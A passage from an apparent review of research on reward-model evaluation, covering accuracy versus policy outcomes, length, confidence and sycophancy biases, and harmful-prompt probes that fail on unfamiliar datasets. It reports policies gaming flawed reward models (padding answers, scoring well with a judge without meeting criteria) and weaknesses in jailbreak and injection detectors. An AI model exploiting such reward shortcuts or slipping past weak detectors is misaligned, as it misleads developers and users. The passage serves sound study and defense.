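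where J is a policy's average score under the true model and π₀ is the policy before optimization. A ratio of 1 means that the proxy worked as well as the truth would have, and a negative ratio means that it made the policy worse.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Kendall's τ, another measure of rank correlation, was 0.66 and 0.47, so if we ignore ties, the more accurate of two proxies gave the better policy about 83 percent of the time under best-of-n and 73 percent under PPO. Accuracy is useful for choosing a reward model, but proxies of similar accuracy gave widely different policies, and under PPO the most accurate proxy often did not produce the best policy.

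Part of the spread reflects how hard PPO's results are to predict. For mathematics prompts, the correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.61 under best-of-n but only 0.15 under PPO, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt changes the policy's behavior on others. A moderate KL penalty seemed to make PPO's results more predictable. In a separate comparison, the correlation rose from 0.48 with no penalty to 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05. But the main experiment, which also had no penalty, gave 0.61, so these estimates are uncertain by 0.1 or more.

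Testing with five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 under best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 under PPO. Part of that gain comes from having more data. With the number of human comparisons held fixed, extra answers per prompt still helped under best-of-n but gave no significant advantage under PPO. Drawing the test answers from the policy that would later be optimized did not consistently help.

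### Random errors and systematic ones

Accuracy would predict the outcome perfectly if a reward model's errors were pure noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus an independent error, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors, and the share of the gain that is real depends only on the relative size of the two. Wen and colleagues worked out the relation between that share, d, and accuracy, a, numerically. It also has a closed form:

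$$d=\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big)$$

A reward model with 72 percent accuracy would deliver 41 percent of the improvement its scores indicate, and one with 90 percent accuracy would deliver 90 percent. Two models with equal accuracy would always do equally well, and optimizing harder would never reduce true quality.

The experimental results did not match this account. As selection became stronger, the true score hardly fell under any proxy when one of the ten models was treated as the truth, but it fell noticeably under nearly all of them when another was. The proxies' errors must therefore have been related to features of the answers, even though the only deliberate difference between the models was random label noise.

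That design probably makes accuracy look more informative than it is. Randomly reversed labels are unrelated to an answer's length, tone or format, so they add noise to the score without teaching the model a particular shortcut. Real candidate reward models differ in their base models and training data, and each may have learned a different shortcut. The ten models also shared a base model and prompts, so if they all wrongly reward some feature, as Eisenstein's reward models did with lists, the experiment counts that feature as true quality.

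Wen and colleagues partly addressed this in an appendix, though only for best-of-n. They varied the size of the base model in one test and the amount of training data in another, and the correlation was much lower in the second test. They suggest that the models in that test may have been too close in accuracy for the metric to distinguish them.

Shang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, using 13 existing reward models with a wide range of benchmark scores to train each of four language models, with three runs for every combination. Another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human judgment. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement measured by ArmoRM stayed below 0.4 for every language model and was negative in some settings. Wen and colleagues used a different algorithm and a different stand-in for human judgment, so the figures aren't strictly comparable,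 but the drop is what one would expect when reward models differ in more than random noise.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with no ranking errors can still be a poor choice for reinforcement learning. The policy learns from the gaps between scores, which accuracy does not measure.

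Suppose a policy gives two answers with equal probability. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the pair correctly. Policy gradient raises the better answer's logit, the number the policy converts into a probability, at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. The rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 with the first reward model and 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 with the second, so learning starts out 40 times slower with the second.

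The general result concerns reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to answers drawn from the policy. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance at the start of training}\big)^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy. The proof also shows that when the variance is low, the gradient and the higher derivatives of the objective are all small, which rules out a slow start followed by a sudden acceleration.

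For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, the paper proves that there is always a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to improve the policy, and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it quickly. The inaccurate model gives one good answer a much higher score than everything else and can rank the rest almost entirely wrongly. This is an extreme construction, and the paper doesn't claim that accurate reward models tend to improve policies slowly. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models improve the policy quickly and others slowly.

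The experiments used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and again took ArmoRM's scores as the truth. The team trained five reward models on different mixtures of data. They made a sixth by compressing the gaps between ArmoRM's scores while keeping their order, so it was perfectly accurate. Its reward variance was 0.11. The other five had variances of 0.31 to 0.63, but were only 59 to 66 percent accurate on the policy's own answers. The team put all the scores on a common scale because multiplying a model's scores by a constant changes their variance.

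The perfectly accurate model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxies even worked better than training directly on ArmoRM's scores. After one epoch, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. These correlations come from only a few reward models, including one built to have high accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlation doesn't establish a general trend. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

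Slow learning is easier to detect during training than a wrong target. When a reward model's scores are too close together, the proxy score and the true quality both rise slowly. A developer can see this in the flat training curve and train for longer or choose another reward model. When the target is wrong, the proxy score rises as hoped, so the curve looks healthy. Razin and colleagues observed this when they trained several language models with four publicly available reward models. The least accurate reward model had the highest reward variance and produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in the true reward. In longer runs with the less accurate proxies, the true reward levelled off earlier than it did when training directly on the true reward, and could eventually fall.

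Low variance therefore makes a reward model less useful but not dangerous, whereas a wrong target causes the harm that certification is supposed to rule out. The distinction also depends on how developers use the scores. Best-of-n takes only the top-ranked answer, so the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. In reinforcement learning the gaps do matter, and they depend on which answers the policy tends to give. As a result, the ranking of the four public reward models changed from one language model to another. No single accuracy figure measured without reference to a policy could have predicted the best reward model for every language model.

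Shang and colleagues found another way a ranking error can help. Because probable answers have more effect on the policy gradient, a mediocre answer the policy gives often can keep it from learning an excellent one it gives rarely. In one of their simulations, the best answer had a reward of 1, a more common one had 0.8, and all the rest had −1. Training on these true rewards first drove the policy toward the 0.8 answer, where it stalled. Wrongly scoring that answer −1 led the policy directly to the best one. The team used this analysis to adjust the accuracy measure so that it does not count a misranking when all the rejected answers score below the policy's current average. The adjusted measure usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4.

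In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that training with the most accurate judge produced the weakest policy. Their judges classify whether an answer to a science question meets each item on a list of criteria. Each judge is a probe, a simple classifier that takes a frozen language model's internal activations as input and is trained on GPT-4o's labels. The table shows each judge's agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers, alongside GPT-4o's rating of the policy trained with that judge. Agreement is measured by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. GPT-4o rated the untrained policy 0.232.

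| Size of the judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The training algorithm compares four answers to the same prompt and learns from the differences between their scores. In a sample taken late in training, the 8-billion-parameter judge gave nearly the same score to all four answers in every group. Xie and colleagues suggest that this left the policy with little to learn from, which resembles the effect Razin and colleagues described. But the judge's scores were bunched near the maximum, while GPT-4o rated the same policy at only 0.506, so the policy may also have learned to score well with the judge without meeting the criteria. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. It is also small, with one training run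 per judge and 100 test prompts. The agreement figures come from probes fitted on more labels than the probes used in training.

### What current benchmarks predict

Developers often choose a reward model from a public leaderboard instead of testing their own. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried to build a more informative benchmark with *RewardBench 2*. It has 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users, and for most of them the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The new scores correlate strongly with results under best-of-n sampling, which supports using accuracy to choose a reward model for best-of-n.

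For PPO, Malik and colleagues found benchmark scores helpful but insufficient. Even a reward model that ranked high on the benchmark could give much worse results when it and the policy came from different families of base models. They advise against simply choosing the top-ranked model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, similarly found in practice that RewardBench scores generally tracked reward-model quality, but a higher score did not reliably give a better policy on ArenaHard, a test of general chat ability. The particular reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more than its score.

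*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. Their accuracies on three benchmarks were nearly equal: 74.1 and 74.7 percent, 87.9 and 88.5 percent, and 65.2 and 65.1 percent. The researchers used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but while the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general ability, the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

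The reward models' written reasoning offered a clue that their accuracy did not. Lai and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to check whether each correct choice rested on the right reasons. In their example, someone's presentation has gone badly, and a reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply but justifies the choice by the reply's bullet points. On HelpSteer3, one of the three benchmarks, 59 percent of RRM-32B's correct choices had reasons that did not match the reference, compared with 40 percent for Qwen3-14B. Training Qwen3-14B only to choose correctly raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1 to 75.5 percent, but also raised the share of its correct choices with mismatched reasons from 40.0 to 46.9 percent.

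Across the reward models tested, plain accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policy's average performance, depending on the benchmark. A stricter score, which counts a choice as correct only if the reasons given for it are also sound, had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. This is limited evidence that the stricter score nearly solves the problem. Only a few reward models were tested, and their accuracies on HelpSteer3 all fell between about 73 and 76 percent, which makes a low correlation for accuracy more likely. Gemini 3 Pro also helped write the reference reasons that it later used to judge the reward models' reasons. And a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its choice.

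The stricter score also did poorly on close comparisons. Lai and colleagues tested the original Qwen3 model and a version trained only to choose correctly, at both 8 and 14 billion parameters. On HelpSteer3, the stricter score was higher for the trained version at 8 billion parameters (40.4 to 39.5), but the original produced the slightly better policy (58.1 to 57.6). At 14 billion, the score was higher for the original (44.5 to 40.1), but the trained version produced the slightly better policy (59.4 to 59.1). The high correlation therefore probably comes from the larger differences between RRM-32B and the models the team trained to give sound reasons.

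## Reward models that learned response length

When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against their reward models, summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Other teams had already seen answers get longer during this kind of training, and most had treated this as a side effect of PPO. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced it mainly to the reward models.

The researchers used three preference datasets with different sources of labels. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites, and the answer with more upvotes counts as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, with prompts designed to make one more helpful. For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model from the 7-billion-parameter Llama and optimized a policy against it with PPO. The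 average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

### Comparing answers of similar length

The policies might have learned to write better answers that also happened to be longer. To check, the team sorted the answers from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the average score rose within each band. The average of these increases across the bands is the part of the gain that remains with length held fixed.

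| Dataset | Total rise in score | Rise at fixed length | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came from moving answers into longer bands, where scores were already higher. The remaining 2 percent is an uncertain estimate, because training changed the lengths so much that few bands contained answers from both before and after. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the average answer grew only to 120 tokens, and the remaining share was 15 percent. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the length limit before training and had little room to grow.

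The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that scores only length, $1-|\text{length}/L-1|$, and gives its highest score at a target length L. Simulated judges built from OpenAI's language models compared each trained policy's answers with the original policy's on 500 prompts per dataset. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the formula won 56 percent of comparisons and the one trained with the learned reward won 58 percent. The corresponding figures were 59 and 58 percent on Stack, and 64 and 63 percent on RLCD. With 500 prompts, each figure is uncertain by about four points, so the learned reward had no detectable advantage over the formula.

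Singhal and colleagues warn that their simulated judges may favor long answers, but that can't fully explain these results. The longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT policy averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 percent of the time, while the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent. When that policy was trained without the KL penalty, its answers were longer but its win rate fell to 53 percent. The team suggests that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

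Longer answers can also be more informative. When asked which mixture a magnet would separate, the original WebGPT policy chose paper cups and plastic cups. After training with the learned reward, it chose iron and aluminum nails and explained why the other options were wrong. But when asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the trained policy discussed safety and medical conditions at length before concluding that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice.

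### Why the held-out score did not expose the shortcut

A rule that always picks the longer answer is right on 55.7 percent of WebGPT pairs, 59.6 percent of Stack pairs and 63.1 percent of RLCD pairs. The reward models amplified this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score, which averaged 0.72 among eight answers to the same WebGPT prompt.

The team tried to remove the preference for length by changing the training data. One method discarded pairs until the preferred answer was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount. Another added artificial pairs in which an answer to the question asked was preferred to an answer to a different question.

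| Training data | WebGPT accuracy | Length correlation | Stack accuracy | Length correlation | RLCD accuracy | Length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70% | 0.55 | 80% | 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
| With artificial pairs | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 | 80% | 0.43 |

Balancing the WebGPT data removed the correlation with length but left the reward model's accuracy barely above chance. A developer choosing between the two models by held-out accuracy would have kept the one that rewards length. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from discarding training pairs, but accuracy should fall even without that, because length helps predict the test labels, as surgical ink did for the skin-lesion classifier.

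The incentive to use length is strong enough to override weak evidence from content. Suppose length and content give independent evidence about which of two answers a labeler preferred. On WebGPT, length alone favors the longer answer by odds of 55.7 to 44.3, or 1.26 to 1. If content alone gives the shorter answer a 55 percent chance of being preferred, or odds of 1.22 to 1, the most accurate prediction is still the longer answer. The same is true whenever content alone gives the shorter answer less than a 55.7 percent chance.

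The reward models seem to have learned little from most training pairs. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs over several passes through the data and found that the gap between the two answers' scores usually stayed near zero. When a model scored one answer much higher, it was usually the longer one, even where the shorter one was labeled as better. A larger, 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate. The preference for longer answers depends on the training data, however. A reward model trained on harmlessness judgments gave longer answers somewhat lower scores, and PPO with that model did not make answers longer.

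Validation could not distinguish the reward model trained with the artificial pairs from the original. Accuracy on WebGPT changed by one point, well within the 3.4-point margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a test set of about 1,600 pairs, but the correlation between reward and length fell by half. The policy trained with this model averaged 139 tokens instead of 230, and the simulated judges rated the two policies about equally.

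On Stack, the balanced reward model was eight points less accurate than the original, but the policy trained with it won 57 percent of comparisons against the standard policy. The new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, so any bias toward length in the judges would have lowered its win rate. Balancing did not help on RLCD, where the reward model still scored longer answers higher and the new policy won only 44 percent of comparisons.

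### Overcorrection in newer reward models

Developers have since filtered their preference data to reduce this bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for it. The five included Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. For each school math problem in a set, the researchers had a language model write a wrong solution, a correct one of similar length, and a verbose version of the correct one. The wrong solutions averaged 184 words, the correct ones 171, and the verbose versions 477. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct solution to the wrong one. The last column gives the results after a correction described below.

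| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were similar in length. On a test set where correct solutions were always verbose, it would have ranked first of the five models. The four newer models have the opposite bias and lost between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct solution became verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this bias to efforts to remove the preference for length.

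The newer models do not always penalize length. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of chatbot answers where people had preferred the shorter, plainer one. The models agreed with people between 20.3 and 50.7 percent of the time, and the figure for a model from the same Skywork series was 22.9 percent.

Selecting pairs this way makes low scores more likely, because some of the chosen pairs are mislabeled. If labelers pick the longer answer 60 percent of the time and the truly better answer 75 percent of the time, even a perfect judge would agree with them on only 56 percent of the pairs where they picked the shorter one. But four of the five models scored below 37 percent, which labeling mistakes alone cannot explain under these assumptions. The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on the kind of prompt, so testing for length bias on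 one task does not establish whether or how it appears on another.

### Confidence, agreement and writing style

Fein and colleagues also tested for biases unrelated to length. When they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops of 9.4 points for DeBERTa and 27.1 for Skywork-Llama-8B. When both answers are wrong, a good reward model should prefer the hedged one, since it is less misleading. On the math questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged answer 0.7 percent of the time. Training a policy on such scores would encourage confident wording whether or not the answer is right.

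The test for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, used only questions that the reward model got right on its own. The team then added a wrong answer to the user's message as the user's opinion. The reward models switched to that answer on 24 to 63 percent of questions, and Skywork-Llama-8B switched on 31 percent.

To measure sensitivity to writing style, the team calculated how probable each of 4,800 answers was under each of ten language models, relative to the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, though one reached 0.37. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B. The team treats this as a bias toward familiar style, but such text may also be better, and the correlation can't separate the two explanations.

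### Subtracting a feature from the score

The correction in the table works without retraining. Write h for the vector, a long list of numbers, that a reward model's final layer turns into a score. Fein and colleagues ran verbose and concise correct answers to the same questions through the model and recorded h for each. They averaged the vectors of the verbose answers, subtracted the average for the concise ones, and scaled the difference to length one. The result is a probe, p, the direction in which verbose answers differ from concise ones. For any new answer, the product p·h measures how far its vector extends in that direction, and the correction removes that part:

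$$h' = h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

With α = 1, which the team used for length, nothing remains in the direction of p. The final layer then scores h′ instead of h. If that layer is linear with weights w, as is usual, the corrected score is

$$r' = r-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p)$$

The last factor, w·p, is the weight the reward model gives to verbosity. An answer with p·h = 4 loses two points if this weight is 0.5 and gains two if it is −0.5, so the same procedure can correct a model that rewards length or one that penalizes it. To remove several features together, the team first makes the features' probes perpendicular so that the correction doesn't subtract any shared part twice.

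The correction brought DeBERTa back to roughly chance, because it had no other signal of correctness. The newer models recovered between 2 and 19 points on verbose solutions and lost almost nothing on concise ones. A similar probe for uncertainty cut the average penalty for hedging to under two points in every model.

These changes barely affected benchmark accuracy. Skywork-Llama-8B scored 89.4 percent on RewardBench 2 before the uncertainty correction and 89.3 percent after it. On math questions, the same correction raised the model's preference for a hedged wrong answer over a confident wrong one from 0.7 to 60.2 percent. A developer looking only at the benchmark could not have told which version penalized honest uncertainty.

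The length correction mattered less when Fein and colleagues used the reward models to choose among 64 solutions to new math problems. Average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, and no other model changed by more than 0.2 points. Even before the correction, the newer models' scores had almost no correlation with length among those solutions. A bias that is clear in a stress test can therefore have little effect on a particular use.

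This method did not work for sycophancy, because the direction that represents agreement with the user also carries useful information. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on one set of questions, the correction reduced how often a wrong suggestion misled the model from 54.5 to 30.2 percent, but it also reduced how often a correct suggestion fixed a mistake from 65.9 to 26.2 percent. The team argues that style is also too entangled with content for a simple correction. The evidence for this is weaker, because after one direction was removed, a linear classifier could barely detect style in four of the five reward models.

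Lamparth and colleagues found that even a successful correction for length alone can redirect optimization toward confidence or sycophancy.

### Training reward models to ignore such features

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method that does not require anyone to name the unwanted features. It splits the reward model's internal vector into two parts and computes the score from the first part only. A second scorer is trained to predict the labels from the second part, while the reward model is trained to remove any information there that would help the prediction. Yang and colleagues call the first part causal and the second non-causal, but nothing in the objective identifies length as non-causal. If length predicts the labels, training pushes it out of the second part and favors keeping it in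 the first. A penalty on the total information in the first part may counteract this, but the evidence for the method is its test results.

The team trained one reward model on solutions to math problems and another on conversations labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their held-out accuracy was 70.1 percent on mathematics and 72.3 percent on conversations, compared with 67.9 and 70.6 percent for standard reward models. Average gains on outside datasets were slightly larger. In a stress test, the team added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of preferred answers and 20 percent of rejected ones in the conversation training data, while keeping it equally common in both kinds of answer in the test data. The standard model's held-out accuracy fell by 11.4 points and the new model's by 1.7.

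Their comparison with InfoRM, an earlier method for filtering out irrelevant information, shows that reward models with similar validation accuracy can produce very different policies, even when validation includes outside data. InfoRM's accuracy was within two points of the standard reward model's on held-out math pairs and within half a point on outside math datasets. But the policy trained with InfoRM solved 48.0 percent of held-out problems, while the policy trained with the standard model solved 67.8 percent.

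In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) kept the usual training objective but gave each preference pair a different weight. They measured bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents each answer in a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. Their standard reward model, trained on about 75,000 pairs, was right 87.6 percent of the time when the correct answer had the richer style and 42.4 percent of the time when the wrong answer did.

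To find a weight for each training pair, the team sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained model. If a pair's loss rises and falls with the loss on a group of benchmark questions across these copies, giving that pair more weight should improve performance on the group. The team chose weights to improve results where style favors the wrong answer and worsen them where it favors the correct one. About 5 percent of the weights were negative, and for those pairs the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

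Retraining with these weights raised accuracy from 42.4 to 56.6 percent where style favored the wrong answer and lowered it from 87.6 to 73.6 percent where style favored the correct one. The overall RM-Bench score barely changed, from 66.9 to 66.4 percent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they took both the target and the evaluation from RM-Bench and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark was fully held out.

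The new weights also lowered accuracy on safety questions that a model should answer, from 96.3 to 52.2 percent when the correct answer had the richer style and from 92.2 to 75.4 percent when both answers had the same style. The wrong answer to these questions is a refusal, which is usually short, so a reward model that discounts length becomes more likely to score it above the correct answer. The team traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed the cause with another training experiment.

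## Detectors of harmful prompts that fail on unfamiliar datasets

Classifiers of harmful prompts can learn shortcuts, just as reward models do. The failure is easier to demonstrate in these classifiers because many research groups have published datasets of harmful prompts, so anyone can train a classifier on one dataset and test it on another.

Many of these classifiers are probes, like the judges that Xie and colleagues trained to grade science answers. These probes are small classifiers trained on labelled prompts. They take as input the language model's activations, which are long lists of numbers that the model computes for every token at every layer. Probes need little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. In principle, they can also use any information about a prompt's meaning that the activations contain.

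Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, built probes for seven language models to classify prompts as harmful or harmless, using the last token's activations in the final layer. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset and set aside 20 percent of the prompts for testing, where accuracy was above 98 percent. They then tested the probes on datasets absent from training. The table shows the percentage of prompts classified correctly by probes trained on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and ForbiddenQuestions, a set of harmful prompts.

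| Language model | Held-out, same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 99.4 | 94.8 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

The probe on Gemma-3-27B missed every harmful prompt in HarmBench. Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval, another dataset of harmful prompts, did better, but none caught more than 31 percent of HarmBench or 44 percent of AdvBench.

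### Wording or meaning

Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned the wording of the training prompts rather than their harmfulness. They first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short sequences of words. These scored between 84 and 100 percent on held-out data, mostly above 95. A held-out score in the high nineties is no evidence that a probe has learned to recognize harm, since a method that has no access to meaning scores nearly as high. This doesn't show that the probes also rely on wording, but probes on a model's first layer, where the model has hardly begun to combine words, scored 94 to 98 percent, which makes it more likely that the probes learned a shallow rule.

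In the second experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged between 63 and 92 percent of the rewrites, so they must respond to something besides harmful content, unless many of the rewrites kept some of the original meaning.

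The third experiment tested whether leftover meaning had caused the flags. GPT-4o reworded the innocent prompts without changing their meaning, and the probes then classified 83 to 100 percent of them correctly. Rewording should not have removed flags caused by meaning, so the phrasing must have mattered. The result is weaker evidence that the probes can recognise harmless prompts. In the earlier tests, they had passed most unfamiliar prompts, including harmful ones, so they may have passed these paraphrases only because they were unfamiliar. Testing the probes on harmful originals paraphrased in the same way would separate the two explanations.

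Individual words also affected the probes' results. The probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a dataset of questions such as how to kill a Python process. Yet three of the language models, when asked directly whether a prompt was malicious, were right at least 96.5 percent of the time on each of four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench, so they could evidently distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes probably failed to learn this distinction because wording alone was enough to separate their training datasets.

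### Questions and commands

One possible shortcut is to treat questions as harmful. This would separate much of the data, because ForbiddenQuestions contains questions while Alpaca contains many commands, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". A probe that used this shortcut would classify the harmful prompts in AdvBench as harmless because they are phrased as commands, which would explain the scores near zero.

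However, this can't be the whole explanation. Dolly includes harmless questions, such as one about the difference between hardwood and softwood, yet the probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions passed 89 to 95 percent of Dolly's prompts. A probe that flagged every question should have passed far fewer. In the rewriting experiment, some probes were also trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, which both contain commands, and those probes still flagged most of the innocent rewrites. Wang and colleagues did not test the distinction between questions and commands separately. Their results better fit the broader rule that a probe flags prompts that resemble its harmful training set in several ways and passes nearly everything else.

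### A misplaced threshold or a poor ranking

A probe with near-zero accuracy on an all-harmful dataset may still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A probe gives each prompt a score and flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0, and on new data every harmful prompt scores about −2 and every harmless one about −6. The probe flags none of the harmful prompts, but it ranks them all above the harmless ones, so moving the threshold to −4 would correct every mistake.

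Researchers measure ranking separately with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A reward model's accuracy on pairs is calculated the same way. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

The threshold was not the only problem in Wang and colleagues' results, because probes also scored some harmless prompts higher than harmful ones. The Gemma-3-27B probe in the table flagged 10.2 percent of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the harmful HarmBench prompts. Each flagged Dolly prompt therefore scored higher than every HarmBench prompt, so the probe's AUC on these two datasets cannot exceed 0.898. Six of the seven probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench.

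Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured ranking across 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. The harmful prompts included direct requests, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and instructions hidden in emails or other data that a model processes. Fomin works for Zenity, a security company that may have a commercial interest in showing that existing detectors fall short, but the datasets and code are public.

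Fomin used leave-one-dataset-out testing. After merging two datasets that were nearly alike, Fomin trained a probe on all the datasets except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. Ordinary cross-validation draws its test data from the same datasets as the training data. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets left out, so the share of pairs in which the probe ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one rose from 0.4 to 8.8 percent. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

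Six of the datasets come with official test sets, so accuracy can be compared for each one. The two columns use different samples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy on official test set | Accuracy when left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

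The AUC of 0.912 still partly reflects differences in scale between probes, because it pools the scores of 17 separately trained probes. If one probe's scores run higher than another's, prompts from different datasets can be ranked in the wrong order even when each probe ranks the prompts in its own left-out dataset well. Computing the AUC within a single left-out dataset avoids this problem. Among the six datasets that contain both harmful and harmless prompts, this AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some unfamiliar datasets therefore need only a new threshold, while on others the probe ranks prompts poorly.

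### Recognising the dataset

Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe can label their prompts correctly by recognising the dataset. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the source of each prompt, and it was right 96.6 percent of the time using features extracted from the activations and 89.1 percent using the raw activations, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing. But single-label datasets can't account for the whole gap, because the jayavibhav dataset, which is half harmful and half harmless, had the largest drop in the table.

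Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, balancing the classes, and training the probe on a representation that hides the source dataset. These changed average accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source. This raised accuracy on an email dataset by 21 points but lowered it by 34 points on a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of software tools. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Information about the source therefore seems to overlap with information about harm, though Fomin says this does not prove that the overlap causes the gap.

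Training on many datasets appears to help. Fomin's probes detected 90.8 percent of AdvBench and 42.8 percent of HarmBench when each was left out of training, more than any of the probes that Wang and colleagues trained on a single harmful dataset. But AdvBench and HarmBench have similar activations, and when Fomin left out both together, accuracy on direct harmful requests fell by a further 26.5 points. A good result on a left-out dataset may therefore depend on having a similar dataset in the training data.

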